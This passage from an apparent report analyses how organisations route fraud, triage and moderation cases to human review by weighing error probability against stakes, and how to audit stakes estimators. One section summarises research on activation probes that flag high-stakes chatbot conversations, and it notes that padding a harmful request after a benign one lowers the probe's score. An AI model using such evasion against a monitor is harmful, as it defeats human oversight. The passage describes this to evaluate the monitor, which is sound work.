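Most of the protection comes from using the average instead of the median. Moving from the average to the 90th percentile halves the few remaining misses, but raises the share of small payments reviewed unnecessarily by another ten percentage points. Small payments far outnumber large ones, so the extra reviews could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer misses. An estimator this poor would also need the adjustment towards typical cases that Smith and Winkler recommend.

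Routing on a high quantile can also be less cautious than routing on the average. Suppose a £200 payment, if fraudulent, has a 5% chance of leading to a further £30,000 loss. The average loss is £1,700, but the 90th percentile is £200 because 95% of such frauds lose only the original payment. A bank that routed on the 90th percentile would ignore the £30,000. Even if the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile falls below the average once σ exceeds about 2.6. A fixed percentile gives less protection against very rare cases when they account for more of the total loss.

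The rule p × s > t uses the average, so an organisation needs a reason to use a higher figure. One reason is that the average may be too low, since the training data contain few very large cases. Another is that harm can grow faster than the number that measures it. Someone who loses £30,000 may also lose their home, which would make the loss more than 30 times as bad as losing £1,000.

Capping has the opposite effect. In the Text and Video example, ranking by the 90th percentile of views, which is 27 for a new Video, would put that Video at the top of the queue, while the capped index puts it at the bottom. The choice between the two methods depends on whether checking again later could still prevent most of the harm. If all 24 later views of a RedVideo arrived before the reviewer could react, waiting would gain nothing, and the reviewer should take the new Video first. Capping therefore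 suits posts in a queue that the platform rescores often. For payments that can't be recalled and patients about to go home, the average or a higher estimate is more suitable.

Capping also weakens protection against confident errors. Suppose a platform caps predicted views at 50,000 and a review is worth 200 views. A post with p = 0.001 that will get a million views would score 1,000 without the cap. With the cap, it scores at most 50 on its forecast, so it goes unreviewed. The index doesn't cap recent views, so the post can still reach a reviewer, but only after it gets more than 150,000 views in a single period. A platform that uses a cap should set it high and keep the periods short.

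### Sending some categories to review whatever the forecast

For some kinds of case, an organisation may decide not to trust any individual forecast enough to skip the review. Triage already works this way, sending patients who need a lifesaving intervention straight to level 1.

A bank can justify reviewing every payment in a fixed category by estimating the average stakes. The stakes of one payment are hard to estimate, but a bank with thousands of similar payments on record can estimate their average fairly well. Suppose a bank reviews every customer's first payment to an unfamiliar investment firm, at £15 each. The average investment scam in 2025 cost its victim £14,870. If 1% of these payments are fraudulent and one customer in four listens to the reviewer, each review saves about £37 on average, more than twice its cost. If the fraud rate is below the break-even point of about 0.4%,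 the bank would do better to let the estimator choose which of these payments to check.

The rule that defines the category has to use recorded facts, such as whether a customer has paid someone before. Whether a post incites violence is a prediction, and if the primary model makes it, a confident error excludes the post from the category that should have included it. A person can also supply the fact, as in a category that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, proposed in June 2025 under the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Turner reports in *Tech Platforms Face New Ofcom Demands to Block Harmful Content* that a site with livestreams should have a system that makes it clear when a user reports a stream with a risk of imminent physical harm, and human moderators available at all times to act on such reports.

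That proposal suits livestreamed attacks well, because an attack may be over before a forecast of its audience is useful. But it would be expensive, since a small site would have to pay moderators through many nights when nothing happens. In June 2026 Ofcom was still considering responses to the part about moderators, according to its *Crisis response protocol* (2026).

Fixed categories take up reviewers' time even when the reviews find nothing. Each new scandal is a reason to add a category, and few managers will want to be responsible for removing one. As the categories grow, fewer reviewers remain for other cases, which raises t for those cases and pushes some serious ones onto the fast path. An organisation can limit this by giving every category a budget and an expiry date, and by dropping those in which reviewers rarely change a decision. A less strict option is to raise a category's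 score without guaranteeing it a review, as the constant in Meta's formula does for severe posts with few views.

Adversaries can also use published categories to avoid review. If a rule covers every payment above £5,000, a criminal can ask for £4,999. A rule that covers payments to new payees is harder to evade, because a criminal who needs a new victim can hardly avoid being a new payee.

### Holding back a post until someone reviews it

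A platform can sometimes control the stakes instead of forecasting them. Its recommender determines how many strangers see a post, so the platform can stop recommending the post until a reviewer has read it. The author's followers can still see it. This is milder than removal and easy to reverse, though the author loses some of the audience the post would have had while it was new.

If the platform holds back posts that its primary model flags as suspicious, it slows 49 lawful posts for every one that breaks the rules at p = 0.02, and 999 at p = 0.001. A low threshold would be very unfair to lawful posters, and a high one would let every rule-breaking post that the model confidently judges lawful spread freely.

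The platform could instead recommend no post to more than, say, 10,000 people until someone has checked it. Even if the estimator forecasts 500 views for a post that would have reached a million, recommendations can't carry it past 10,000 without a review. The forecast then affects only how early the post joins the review queue. This is the only design here that limits the harm from an underestimate without relying on a model to detect the error, though it can't stop followers from sharing the post among themselves.

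Holding posts for review at a view limit delays everything popular, including breaking news and flood warnings. The number of reviews depends heavily on where the platform sets the limit. If views followed the power law that Cheng and colleagues found for reshares, raising the limit tenfold would cut the number of posts that reach it by a factor of about 16. On a platform where a million posts a day pass 10,000 views, a limit of 100,000 views would then require about 63,000 reviews a day.

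The platform must also decide what happens when reviewers don't get to a post in time. If it releases posts automatically after 48 hours, a rule-breaking post starts to spread again without anyone having read it. If it holds them indefinitely, lawful posts stay blocked until the backlog clears, which would take longest in languages with few reviewers.

#### What Ofcom decided in 2026

According to Turner, Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that platforms should not recommend material with signs that it might be illegal until it had been reviewed. This hold would have been based on suspicion and applied to recommendations to all users.

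The measure Ofcom adopted appears to be narrower. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced the final package on 16 November. It requires services to take more precautions before recommending content to children, to help keep illegal material away from them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* describes this as a duty on "certain platforms". Neither account mentions a general duty to hold back suspect posts from adults. Ofcom expects the rules to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*.

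A narrower rule makes sense if holds mainly harm lawful speech. Children lose less than adults when a platform delays a news clip, and illegal material can do them more harm. But the narrower rule leaves platforms to decide whether to slow posts like those that spread during the 2024 riots.

#### The crisis measures

Ofcom finished its rules on crises earlier, on 9 June 2026, because of those riots. The rules recommend that platforms write a plan for an "extraordinary situation", in which a serious threat to public safety in the UK has very likely come from, or will very likely cause, a sharp rise in illegal content or content harmful to children. The measures apply to large platforms with a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate and threats, and to platforms of any size with a high risk of them.

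The plan has to name the indicators that the platform will monitor. Ofcom's examples include a rise in complaints, a rise in rule-breaking posts, news reports and information from the police. Once the platform judges that a crisis is happening or likely, it should bring in a crisis team as soon as reasonably practicable. Large platforms should also open a dedicated channel for the police to contact them.

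When routing threats, a platform could use these indicators to raise the estimated severity of every threat that names a place in the affected area, including those already on the fast path.

Ofcom's examples of what a platform might do are mostly ways to find and review more posts. They include moving moderators to the crisis, updating their guidance, searching for keywords and having reviewers check trending or viral posts. The list is open-ended but doesn't include slowing the spread of suspect posts. Checking trending posts would probably have missed the three British posts that the Oversight Board reviewed, which had about 1,000 views each. A keyword search could have found the one that called on people to smash mosques, but might well have missed the two images.

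The plan depends on somebody noticing the crisis in time. Meta designated the UK as high-risk only after all three posts had gone up. Ofcom's wording lets a platform act when a crisis is likely, which would help, but acting early would also cause some false alarms, which would take moderators off other work. Ofcom also declined to cover misinformation that is neither illegal nor harmful to children as the Act defines it, so the false claim about the Southport attacker's identity might not have counted towards a crisis.

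After the crisis, or after 90 days if that comes sooner, the platform should record its main decisions and assess whether the plan worked. Ofcom suggests that the platform consider whether its indicators were good enough to start the response in time. A platform doesn't have to publish this analysis or send it to Ofcom unless asked, so outsiders may learn little from it.

The measures are recommendations. A platform may use an alternative if it can show that it works as well, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal Content Codes* from DSIT, the UK's technology department. The government put the amendments before Parliament in June 2026, and either House had 40 days to reject them, according to Ofcom's *Draft amendments (No. 2) to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026).

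### Letting people raise a case's rank

People close to a case may know things that neither model does. Someone who recognised the woman in the Iraqi photo could have told Meta that the beating was real. A nurse can see that a patient has turned grey since the software rated them. These observations are valuable partly because they don't come from the models' inputs, so they are less likely to be wrong in the same cases as the models.

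User reports help only if the system acts on them, and the three reports about the Iraqi photo led to no review. A simple way to use a report is to raise p. Suppose a post has p = 0.02 and a forecast of 1,000 views, and rule-breaking posts are ten times as likely as others to attract such a report. The report raises p to about 17%, and p × s goes from 20 to 170. That is still below the review threshold of 200, so the post stays on the fast path even if it will actually get 50,000 views.

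The report has corrected the primary model's mistake but not the estimator's. To correct both, the platform can set a minimum value of s for certain kinds of report. With a minimum of 5,000 views for reports of threats, the product would be about 850 and the post would get a reviewer. The platform could also send such reports straight to a person, which makes them a fixed category.

Upgrades should be easier to make than downgrades, because always taking the more urgent of two ratings missed the fewest patients in the earlier triage example. A hospital could let any nurse raise a patient's urgency level without approval but require a second person to agree before lowering it. That would also make it harder for a nurse to downgrade a patient under pressure from crowding. Software can follow the same principle by only moving cases up and leaving the ordinary queue intact.

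Each upgrade makes somebody else wait longer. If one doctor is working through the urgent patients at 15 minutes each, 12 unnecessary upgrades add three hours to the wait of anyone behind them. Staff who notice this may stop trusting the top level, and then the patients who belong there lose their priority. Telling nurses how the patients they upgraded turned out would help the nurses learn which signs matter, and would have much smaller drawbacks than limiting the number of upgrades.

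Opponents of a lawful post can report it in large numbers to push it up a platform's review queue. This wastes a reviewer's time, and it does more damage where reports also trigger a hold, because the false reports can then suppress the post until someone reads it. Platforms can reduce the problem by giving more weight to reports from people whose past reports reviewers upheld. Ofcom's codes already use a version of this, in which platforms keep a separate reporting channel for "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in a particular harm.

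Weighting reports by the reporter's past record can lead a platform to overlook a serious threat. Someone who reports a threat against themselves for the first time has no record, and may be the only person who knows that the threat is serious. A platform that weights reports this way should therefore exempt reports of immediate danger and accept that some of them will be false.

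## Testing an estimator whose routing hides the outcomes

An organisation that caps its forecasts, or sets a minimum for certain reports, needs to know how often its estimator is too low. Comparing old forecasts with what happened doesn't reliably show this, because the forecasts helped decide which cases people reviewed, and the reviews changed what happened. A post gets no more views once a reviewer removes it, a patient whom doctors treat in time may never deteriorate, and a payment the bank blocks causes no loss.

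Suppose the estimator forecasts 50,000 views for a threatening post, and a reviewer removes it after 2,000. In the platform's records, the forecast looks 25 times too high, although it may have been exactly right. The further views the post would have received are a censored outcome, because its removal prevents anyone from observing them. The sooner reviewers remove such posts, the more an accurate forecast looks like an overestimate.

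For posts on the fast path, the platform knows how many views they got, but nobody has checked whether they broke the rules.

| What happened to the case | Was the automated decision wrong? | How much harm would an error do? |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer reversed the decision | Yes | Unknown, because the reviewer cut it short |
| A reviewer upheld the decision | No | On record for views, but there was no error |
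| Fast path | Unknown | On record for views, but a fraud loss appears only if the victim reports it |

Testing the estimator requires wrong decisions whose full harm was recorded, and none of these rows provides them. Haimovich and colleagues describe the problem in the top row, where removing a post cuts its history short and makes a forecast for a fixed period difficult or impossible to check. Models that forecast a fixed period can't learn from such posts either.

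### Cases that nobody checked

Statisticians call the gap on the fast path the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes aren't a random sample. Judges may also base their decisions on information that isn't recorded.

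Contraction, the researchers' solution, uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. The researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. They remove the defendants the model rates riskiest until the share still released matches a stricter judge's, then compare the model's failure rate with that judge's. The comparison is fair if the judges see similar defendants.

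A platform could do something similar with its quiet days, when reviewers get further down the queue. It could use their verdicts to see what a shorter list would have missed on a busy day. But it would learn nothing about posts that nobody reads even on the quietest day, which include the estimator's most confident errors.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two assumptions:

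- **Missing at random.** Cases that look the same on record have the same outcomes on average, whether or not anyone selected them.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case has some chance of being selected.

Routing software satisfies the first assumption more easily than a judge does because it uses only recorded inputs, at least until a nurse or a user moves a case. It fails the second completely because a case below the cut-off has no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the other cases and may be wrong about them.

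Without these assumptions, researchers can often calculate only a range, as in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022). For example, if reviewers find that 2% of the decisions just above the cut-off are wrong, and the organisation assumes that the error rate below it is no higher, then between zero and 20,000 of a million fast-path decisions are wrong. Sending a small random sample of the fast-path cases to reviewers narrows the range much more than a better calculation could, because it gives every case some chance of review.

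### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that censors outcomes by sending cases to review is what *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a performative prediction, one that influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant will probably default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Routing usually has the opposite effect, because a high forecast leads to a review that prevents the harm.

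Perdomo and colleagues define a model's performative risk as

**PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)**

θ is the model's settings, Z is a case and its outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. D(θ) is the mix of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions. In an ordinary accuracy test, this mix stays the same whatever the model predicts.

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the penalty is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

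A routing cut-off breaks the last condition. Suppose a type of scam costs victims £2,000 on average, 1% of the payments that look like it are fraudulent, and a review costs £15. The expected loss per payment is £20, so the bank reviews these payments, and its reviewers stop half the scams before any money leaves. The recorded average loss per scam falls to £1,000. After retraining on those records, the estimator puts the expected loss at £10, and the payments take the fast path. The average loss then returns to £2,000, and the next retraining sends the payments back to review, so the routing keeps alternating even though each version of the estimator is accurate for the previous year.

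Even a stable model can give the wrong forecast for routing. Suppose a type of case leads to harm 80% of the time if nobody acts, and staff respond more strongly to higher forecasts, so that every 10 points of forecast above 50% lower the rate of harm by 5 points. This is a version of the biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. The stable forecast is 70%, because acting on it brings the rate of harm down to 70%. That forecast matches the records, but it understates the stakes, which are the 80% rate of harm that would follow without a review.

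Perdomo and colleagues' theory concerns whole populations. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that later work by Kim and Perdomo covers "outcome performativity", where a decision affects a particular individual's outcome. That is closer to the case of a reviewer taking down one post.

### Why better accuracy can mean worse care

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that good accuracy after a model goes into use doesn't mean that it is helping. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best forecasts, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom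 it helped most. These patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model separates the two groups even better than before.

Accuracy here means the AUC, called the C statistic in the triage studies. It can also fall because a model is having a good effect, so a fall is just as hard to interpret. In an invented example, two hospitals each have equal numbers of patients with high and low forecasts. One has been reviewing no patients and the other all of them, and both switch to reviewing only those with high forecasts.

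| | Harm, high forecasts | Harm, low forecasts | Average harm | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 before (no reviews) | 20% | 2% | 11% | 0.73 |
| Hospital 2 before (everyone reviewed) | 4% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.71 |
| Both hospitals after | 4% | 2% | 3% | 0.59 |

The estimator's AUC fell sharply in both hospitals, in the first because reviews protected the patients in most danger, and in the second because patients on the fast path lost a check that had been protecting them. The two hospitals' records after the change are identical, so a team that looked only at those records couldn't tell which had happened.

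Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes did not affect outcomes. By the same reasoning, if an estimator's high forecasts keep coming true despite reviews, that is evidence that the reviews prevent little harm.

The proofs cover a simple case, in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one. The danger extends beyond that case. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies an artificial lung (ECMO) to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. Stem-cell transplant patients might then do worse because they never get ECMO, and if better machines made it worth trying for them, nobody would notice.

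To test a model reliably, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which a random selection of caregivers get access to the model and the others don't. A bank could randomise by branch and a platform by market, then compare the total harm in each group. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because other things change at the same time. The trial would show whether routing by the estimator helps overall, but not which cases the estimator gets wrong.

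### A test in five steps

#### 1. Freeze the forecasts

The system should save each forecast when it routes the case, along with the primary model's p, the cut-off and the versions of both models. Otherwise later information can leak into the test. If a platform forecasts 5,000 views, sends the post down the fast path and later raises the forecast to 40,000, a database that keeps only the latest figure will make the estimator look accurate. A system that scores posts repeatedly should save every forecast with its time.

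#### 2. Audit a random sample of the fast path

Reviewers read a random sample of the cases that the system did not select for review. Appeals and user reports can't replace the sample, because they cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed and reported.

Meta's ranking system already sends reviewers some posts partly to learn from them. According to Avadhanula and colleagues, the system adds a margin for uncertainty to its estimates of severity, and the margin is larger for risk models with little recent evidence. This helps the system learn about new kinds of violation, but it isn't a random audit, because the margin multiplies the risk score. A post that every risk model scores near zero stays near the bottom of the queue, however uncertain the system is.

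If reviewers audit a post immediately and remove it, the platform can't observe how far it would have spread. If they audit it a week later, the platform learns both how far it spread and whether it broke the rules. Waiting does no more harm than leaving the post unaudited, but reviewers will find some threats that an immediate audit could have stopped. A platform could audit part of the sample immediately and the rest later. A hospital should audit immediately, because a patient whom the software ranked too low may still be in the waiting room.

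Auditors also make mistakes, which matter more when real misses are rare. If they wrongly fault one sound decision in 1,000, then 30,000 audits will produce about 30 false misses. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

#### 3. Weight each case by its chance of selection

A sample doesn't have to give every case the same chance, as long as the organisation knows each chance. An audited case with a 1 in 10 chance of selection stands for ten cases, so its result counts ten times. The general formula for the total number of wrong decisions is

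**estimated total = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the audited cases that were wrong**

Suppose a bank sends a million payments down the fast path, 50,000 of them to new payees. It audits 1 in 10 of those 50,000 and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, or 5,950 payments in all. Investigators find 20 frauds among the payments to new payees and one among the others. The weighted estimate is 20 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,200 frauds. Applying the sample's rate of 21 in 5,950 to all the payments would give about 3,500, because payments to new payees are overrepresented in the sample. The weighted estimate is right on average, but a single payment accounts for 1,000 of the 1,200 frauds.

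#### 4. Use outcomes up to the moment of intervention

Reviewed cases still provide some evidence about how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a model forecasts 20,000 further views for a post, including 5,200 in the next six hours, and a reviewer removes the post six hours later. The team can compare the 5,200 with the views the post got in that time. Leaving removed posts out of the test would bias it, because the queue tends to send the fastest-spreading posts to reviewers first.

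Views counted before a reviewer steps in are a weak test of a long-run forecast. In the earlier Hawkes example, halving α doubled a post's expected further views from 20,000 to 40,000, but the two forecasts for the first six hours are close, at about 5,200 and 5,600. If a reviewer steps in at that point, a forecast of half the true total can therefore look nearly correct. Posts that reviewers approved stay up, so their later views help test longer forecasts, though rule-breaking posts may spread differently.

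An organisation could observe the remaining outcomes by randomly leaving some cases with high forecast stakes unreviewed, but this would deliberately expose people to harm. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies the same difficulty in evaluating an unproven system in fields where people currently trust only humans to decide.

#### 5. Repeat after each change

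An audit's results apply to the system as it was when the audited cases were routed. A new primary model gives cases different values of p, so different cases take the fast path. A change to the feed alters how far posts spread, and a new payment feature may give criminals new ways to steal money.

If the team saved the inputs in step 1, it can run a new model on the old audited cases before launch, which is an easy way to find serious problems. It still needs a new sample afterwards, because users change too. Avadhanula and colleagues describe racist comments about Black footballers that used emojis that have no racist meaning elsewhere. An audit done before those comments appeared could not have tested how the system handled them. Because of such changes, Meta's system gives older reviews less weight every hour.

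### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share q of the decisions on the fast path are serious misses. The chance that n random audits find none is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when qn is about 3. An organisation that finds no misses in n audits can therefore be 95% confident that

**miss rate < 3 ÷ n**

Showing that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 audits without a miss. At the Meta reviewers' pace of about 130 a day, one person would need about 230 working days to do them.

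A system that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, 30,000 audits have only a 22% chance of finding no misses. After one miss, the formula becomes 4.7 ÷ n, so the organisation needs about 47,000 audits in total.

Sampling by risk band can greatly reduce the number of audits when the stakes are recorded afterwards. Suppose a platform sends a million posts down the fast path and defines a serious miss as a rule-breaking post that went on to get more than 10,000 views. A week later, only 20,000 posts have got that many. The other 980,000 can't be serious misses, so nobody needs to read them. A rate of 1 in 10,000 across the million posts allows 100 misses, which is 1 in 200 of the 20,000. Three divided by 1/200 is 600, so 600 audits can replace 30,000.

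This shortcut depends on the definition of a miss. It would skip a threat against one person that 300 people saw. A bank would also have to wait until its losses became known.

Dividing cases into bands by the forecast itself is less powerful, because the forecast may be wrong. Suppose the fast path holds a million cases, including 100 serious misses, and 90 of those misses are among the 50,000 cases nearest the cut-off. The organisation has time to audit 10,000 cases.

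| | Audits spread evenly | Half near the cut-off, half on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the estimated number of misses | 100 | 53 |
| Upper limit on misses if the audits find none | 300 | 570 |

Concentrating audits near the cut-off gives a more precise estimate of the number of misses, which an even sample would need about 36,000 audits to match. But this makes it harder to prove that misses are rare, because the 5,000 audits of the other 950,000 cases could overlook hundreds of misses. An organisation should concentrate its audits if it wants to find and fix errors, and spread them out if it has to show a regulator a low miss rate.

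### What each measure hides

With audited cases in hand, the team has to choose how to score the estimator. No single figure is enough.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Whether higher forecasts go with higher stakes | Forecasts that are all far too low, and mistakes among the few largest cases |
| Calibration by band | Whether the average forecast in each band matches the average outcome | Large errors that cancel out within a band |
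| Share of total harm caught at a given review capacity | How much harm the reviewers can reach | Whose harm goes uncaught, and harm missing from the records |
| Distribution of underestimates | How often forecasts are 2, 10 or 100 times too low | Whether the primary decision was also wrong |
| Results by language or patient group | Groups that the estimator serves badly | Problems in groups with few audits |
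| Recall among the primary model's own errors | How many wrong decisions the estimator catches | How uncertain the figure is |

A band can be perfectly calibrated on average and still include a severe underestimate. If the estimator forecasts 1,000 views for each of 100 posts, and 99 of them get 100 views while one gets 90,100, the average is exactly 1,000, but one post got about 90 times its forecast. A team should therefore also check the distribution of underestimates, measured as the ratio of actual to forecast views, and compare these ratios with the shortfall factor, the size of error that makes a case miss review.

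The share of harm caught at a given capacity is the measure closest to the purpose of routing, but it needs to be compared with the best share possible at that capacity. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* reports a similar measure for a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. Contacting the 10% of students with the highest scores reaches 31.8% of those who withdraw. Contacting 20% reaches 50.9%, and contacting 30% reaches 63.4%. The published numbers imply that about 26% of the students withdrew, so even a perfect model could have reached only about 38% of them by selecting 10% of the students.

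Those figures count every student equally, but the stakes of posts and payments vary widely. If ten wrong decisions cost £100,000 in total and one of them cost £90,000, catching the other nine would give a recall of 90% but prevent only 10% of the harm.

Censoring makes this measure hard to calculate, because the harm that reviewers prevented is never recorded. Platforms tend to fill the gap with forecasts. Integrity Value uses predicted views, so Meta's reported 13% gain depends partly on its own forecasts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* also evaluates review queues by predicted rule-breaking views. An estimator that exaggerates the reach of every post it sends to reviewers will seem to catch more harm. Freezing the forecasts and using a separate model for scoring would reduce this risk.

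Results by group require many more audits. To show that the miss rate in one language is below 1%, a platform needs 300 audits in that language with no misses, or 6,000 for 20 languages. Difficult markets can also drop out of a test. Meta's 2021 trial of its ranking system initially included the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets, but Avadhanula and colleagues removed them midway because of world events. The 13% therefore doesn't apply to those markets, even though threats in a language are most likely to matter during a crisis.

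Recall among the primary model's own errors is the most direct test of the estimator, because the estimator's errors can be correlated with the primary model's, making it much worse on these cases than on others. It is also the least stable measure. Suppose reviewers find 90 serious errors among the cases that the estimator rated as high-stakes, and auditors who read 1 in 100 of the other cases find one more. That one error represents 100, so the estimated recall is 90 out of 190, or 47%. It would have been 100% if the auditors had found none and 31% if they had found two.

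### A stakes classifier tested on unfamiliar data

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses some of these measures to test a stakes estimator for chatbots. The estimator is trained to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. It is a probe, a very small model whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Because the probe reuses what the language model, Llama-3.3-70B, has already computed, it takes about a million times less computation to run than a separate medium-sized language model.

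The team avoided censored outcomes by using judgements of the text as labels. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in English, French, German and Hindi, in matched pairs of high and low stakes, and rate the stakes of each from 1 to 10. They dropped examples with ratings of 4 to 7 or low confidence. They then tested the probe on six outside datasets, which GPT-4o had labelled in the same way. These included doctors' reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

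The probe's AUC was over 0.99 on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. Testing it only on familiar data would therefore have greatly overestimated its performance. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved the results.

At a cut-off where the probe wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. Half the conversations in the test collections were high-stakes, unlike in most real traffic. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, the probe would flag about 1,420 out of 100,000. About 430 of those would be high-stakes, and the probe would miss another 570 high-stakes conversations.

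The probe's errors were mostly in the dangerous direction, because it tended to rate the stakes lower than GPT-4o did. The researchers found several reasons for low scores:

- **Wording.** Humour sometimes lowered the score, and so did phrases such as "minor wound" in situations that were actually serious.
- **Padding.** A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona itinerary.
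- **Missing context.** A question about a share price is routine in most chats but high-stakes when an agent supplies prices for live trading. The probe missed many cases like this.

More training on text alone may not fix the last problem, because the stakes depend on what someone will do with the answer. An organisation could supply that context by raising the estimate for every conversation in its trading product.

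McKenzie and colleagues also tried using the probe as a first filter. They sent conversations with scores near the middle of the ranking to a larger language model and averaged the two scores, which often worked better than either model alone for the same amount of compute. But a high-stakes conversation that the probe confidently scored as low-stakes would never reach the larger model. They say they wouldn't recommend this setup for a real deployment, where they would expect the probe to flag high-stakes cases for further checks.

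The labels limit what we can conclude from the test. People who checked 20 examples from each collection agreed with GPT-4o's high-or-low label 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On the prompts meant to provoke harm, which often depend on cultural knowledge, they agreed with each other only 58% of the time. Dropping the ambiguous examples also made the test easier than real use, where the system has to route every case.

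The researchers measured how well the probe predicts GPT-4o's opinion of the stakes. They didn't check whether anyone came to harm or report how often the probe caught conversations in which Llama gave a bad answer. A company that wanted to use such a probe for routing could estimate how often it misses bad answers by having people read a random sample of the conversations the probe scored as low-stakes, and record the stakes and whether the chatbot's answer was wrong.

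## How much validation the estimator should get

Validation means checking that a model works well enough for its purpose, both before its first use and while it runs. For a stakes estimator, that can take thousands of audits, and the organisation also has a primary model to test. It could give both models the same scrutiny, or treat the estimator as a minor tool for organising reviewers' work. The right choice depends mostly on whether a case that the estimator ranks too low is reviewed late or never seen by a person.

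### Why a low forecast can matter as much as a wrong decision

On the fast path, a serious error gets through when the primary model makes a mistake and the estimator gives the case too low a forecast. If reviewers correct every mistake they see, then

**unreviewed errors = high-stakes cases × primary model's error rate × share of those errors the estimator misses**

In the earlier example, the primary model got 2% of 10,000 high-stakes cases wrong and the estimator missed half of those errors, which left 100 unreviewed. Halving either percentage would cut the 100 to 50. Suppose the organisation can fund only one of two projects. The first would reduce the primary model's error rate from 2% to 1.8%, leaving 90 errors unreviewed, and the second would reduce the estimator's miss rate from 50% to 30%, leaving 60. The organisation needs to measure both rates to compare the projects.

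The formula covers only serious errors. The primary model also makes mistakes on low-stakes cases, which the estimator isn't meant to catch, so the primary model's accuracy affects more people than the estimator's does. But reviewers find some of the primary model's mistakes during their normal work, while the estimator's underestimates go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

Several primary models may also share one estimator. Meta's Integrity Value combines many specialised risk models with a forecast of views. If that forecast is too low for accounts with few followers, threats, scams and hate speech from those accounts all lose priority. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to assess risk across all their models together, because models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

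Sharing view forecasts between primary models reduces the testing needed, since one test of the forecasts covers every model that uses them. But the team still has to measure how often the forecast is too low on the bullying classifier's mistakes, and separately on the scam classifier's.

### How banks validate loss models

Bank lending is the clearest precedent for equal validation. Banks must hold capital to absorb losses on their loans, and some are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much. Two of the quantities they model, the loss given default and the exposure, together make up s.

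The Basel framework, the international standard for bank capital published by the Bank for International Settlements, generally requires banks that use their own ratings to estimate the probability of default themselves and validate the estimates. Banks that also use their own estimates of loss given default and exposure must meet further requirements for each. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Validation of Internal Estimates* (2008), which follows the Basel approach, requires banks to validate "all relevant risk components". Banks must regularly compare forecast default rates with actual ones, and those on the advanced approach must do the same for loss given default and exposure.

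The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation puts the Basel standard into EU law. According to the European Association of Public Banks (EAPB), the European Central Bank's guide for supervised banks calls for certain in-depth validation analyses every three years and a new initial validation after every material change to a model. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to update their models in response to regular reviews and independent validation.

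A bank that hasn't qualified to use its own loss estimates has to use values set in the rules. Floors also limit how far a bank can rely on a model that predicts very low risk. BIS sets a minimum default probability of 0.05% for loans to companies and banks. If a bank's model puts the chance of default on a £1 million loan at 0.001%, and the loss given default is 40%, the expected loss would be £4, but the floor raises it to £200.

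Both ideas would work in routing. An organisation that hasn't tested its forecasts for some kind of case could use a fixed, cautious value of s for that kind until it has. It could also set a minimum value for p. If a bank's reviews cost £15 and the minimum is 0.05%, every payment with estimated stakes above £30,000 gets a review, however high the primary model's confidence. This would catch confident errors on very large payments, as long as the estimator puts their stakes above £30,000. But people would also have to check every genuine payment of that size.

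Capital rules exist to keep banks solvent, not to decide which loans a person checks. Validation is also easier for lenders, because they eventually learn how much they lost on each loan that defaulted. The rules are still good evidence that organisations can validate a forecast of loss size as carefully as a forecast of whether a loss will occur.

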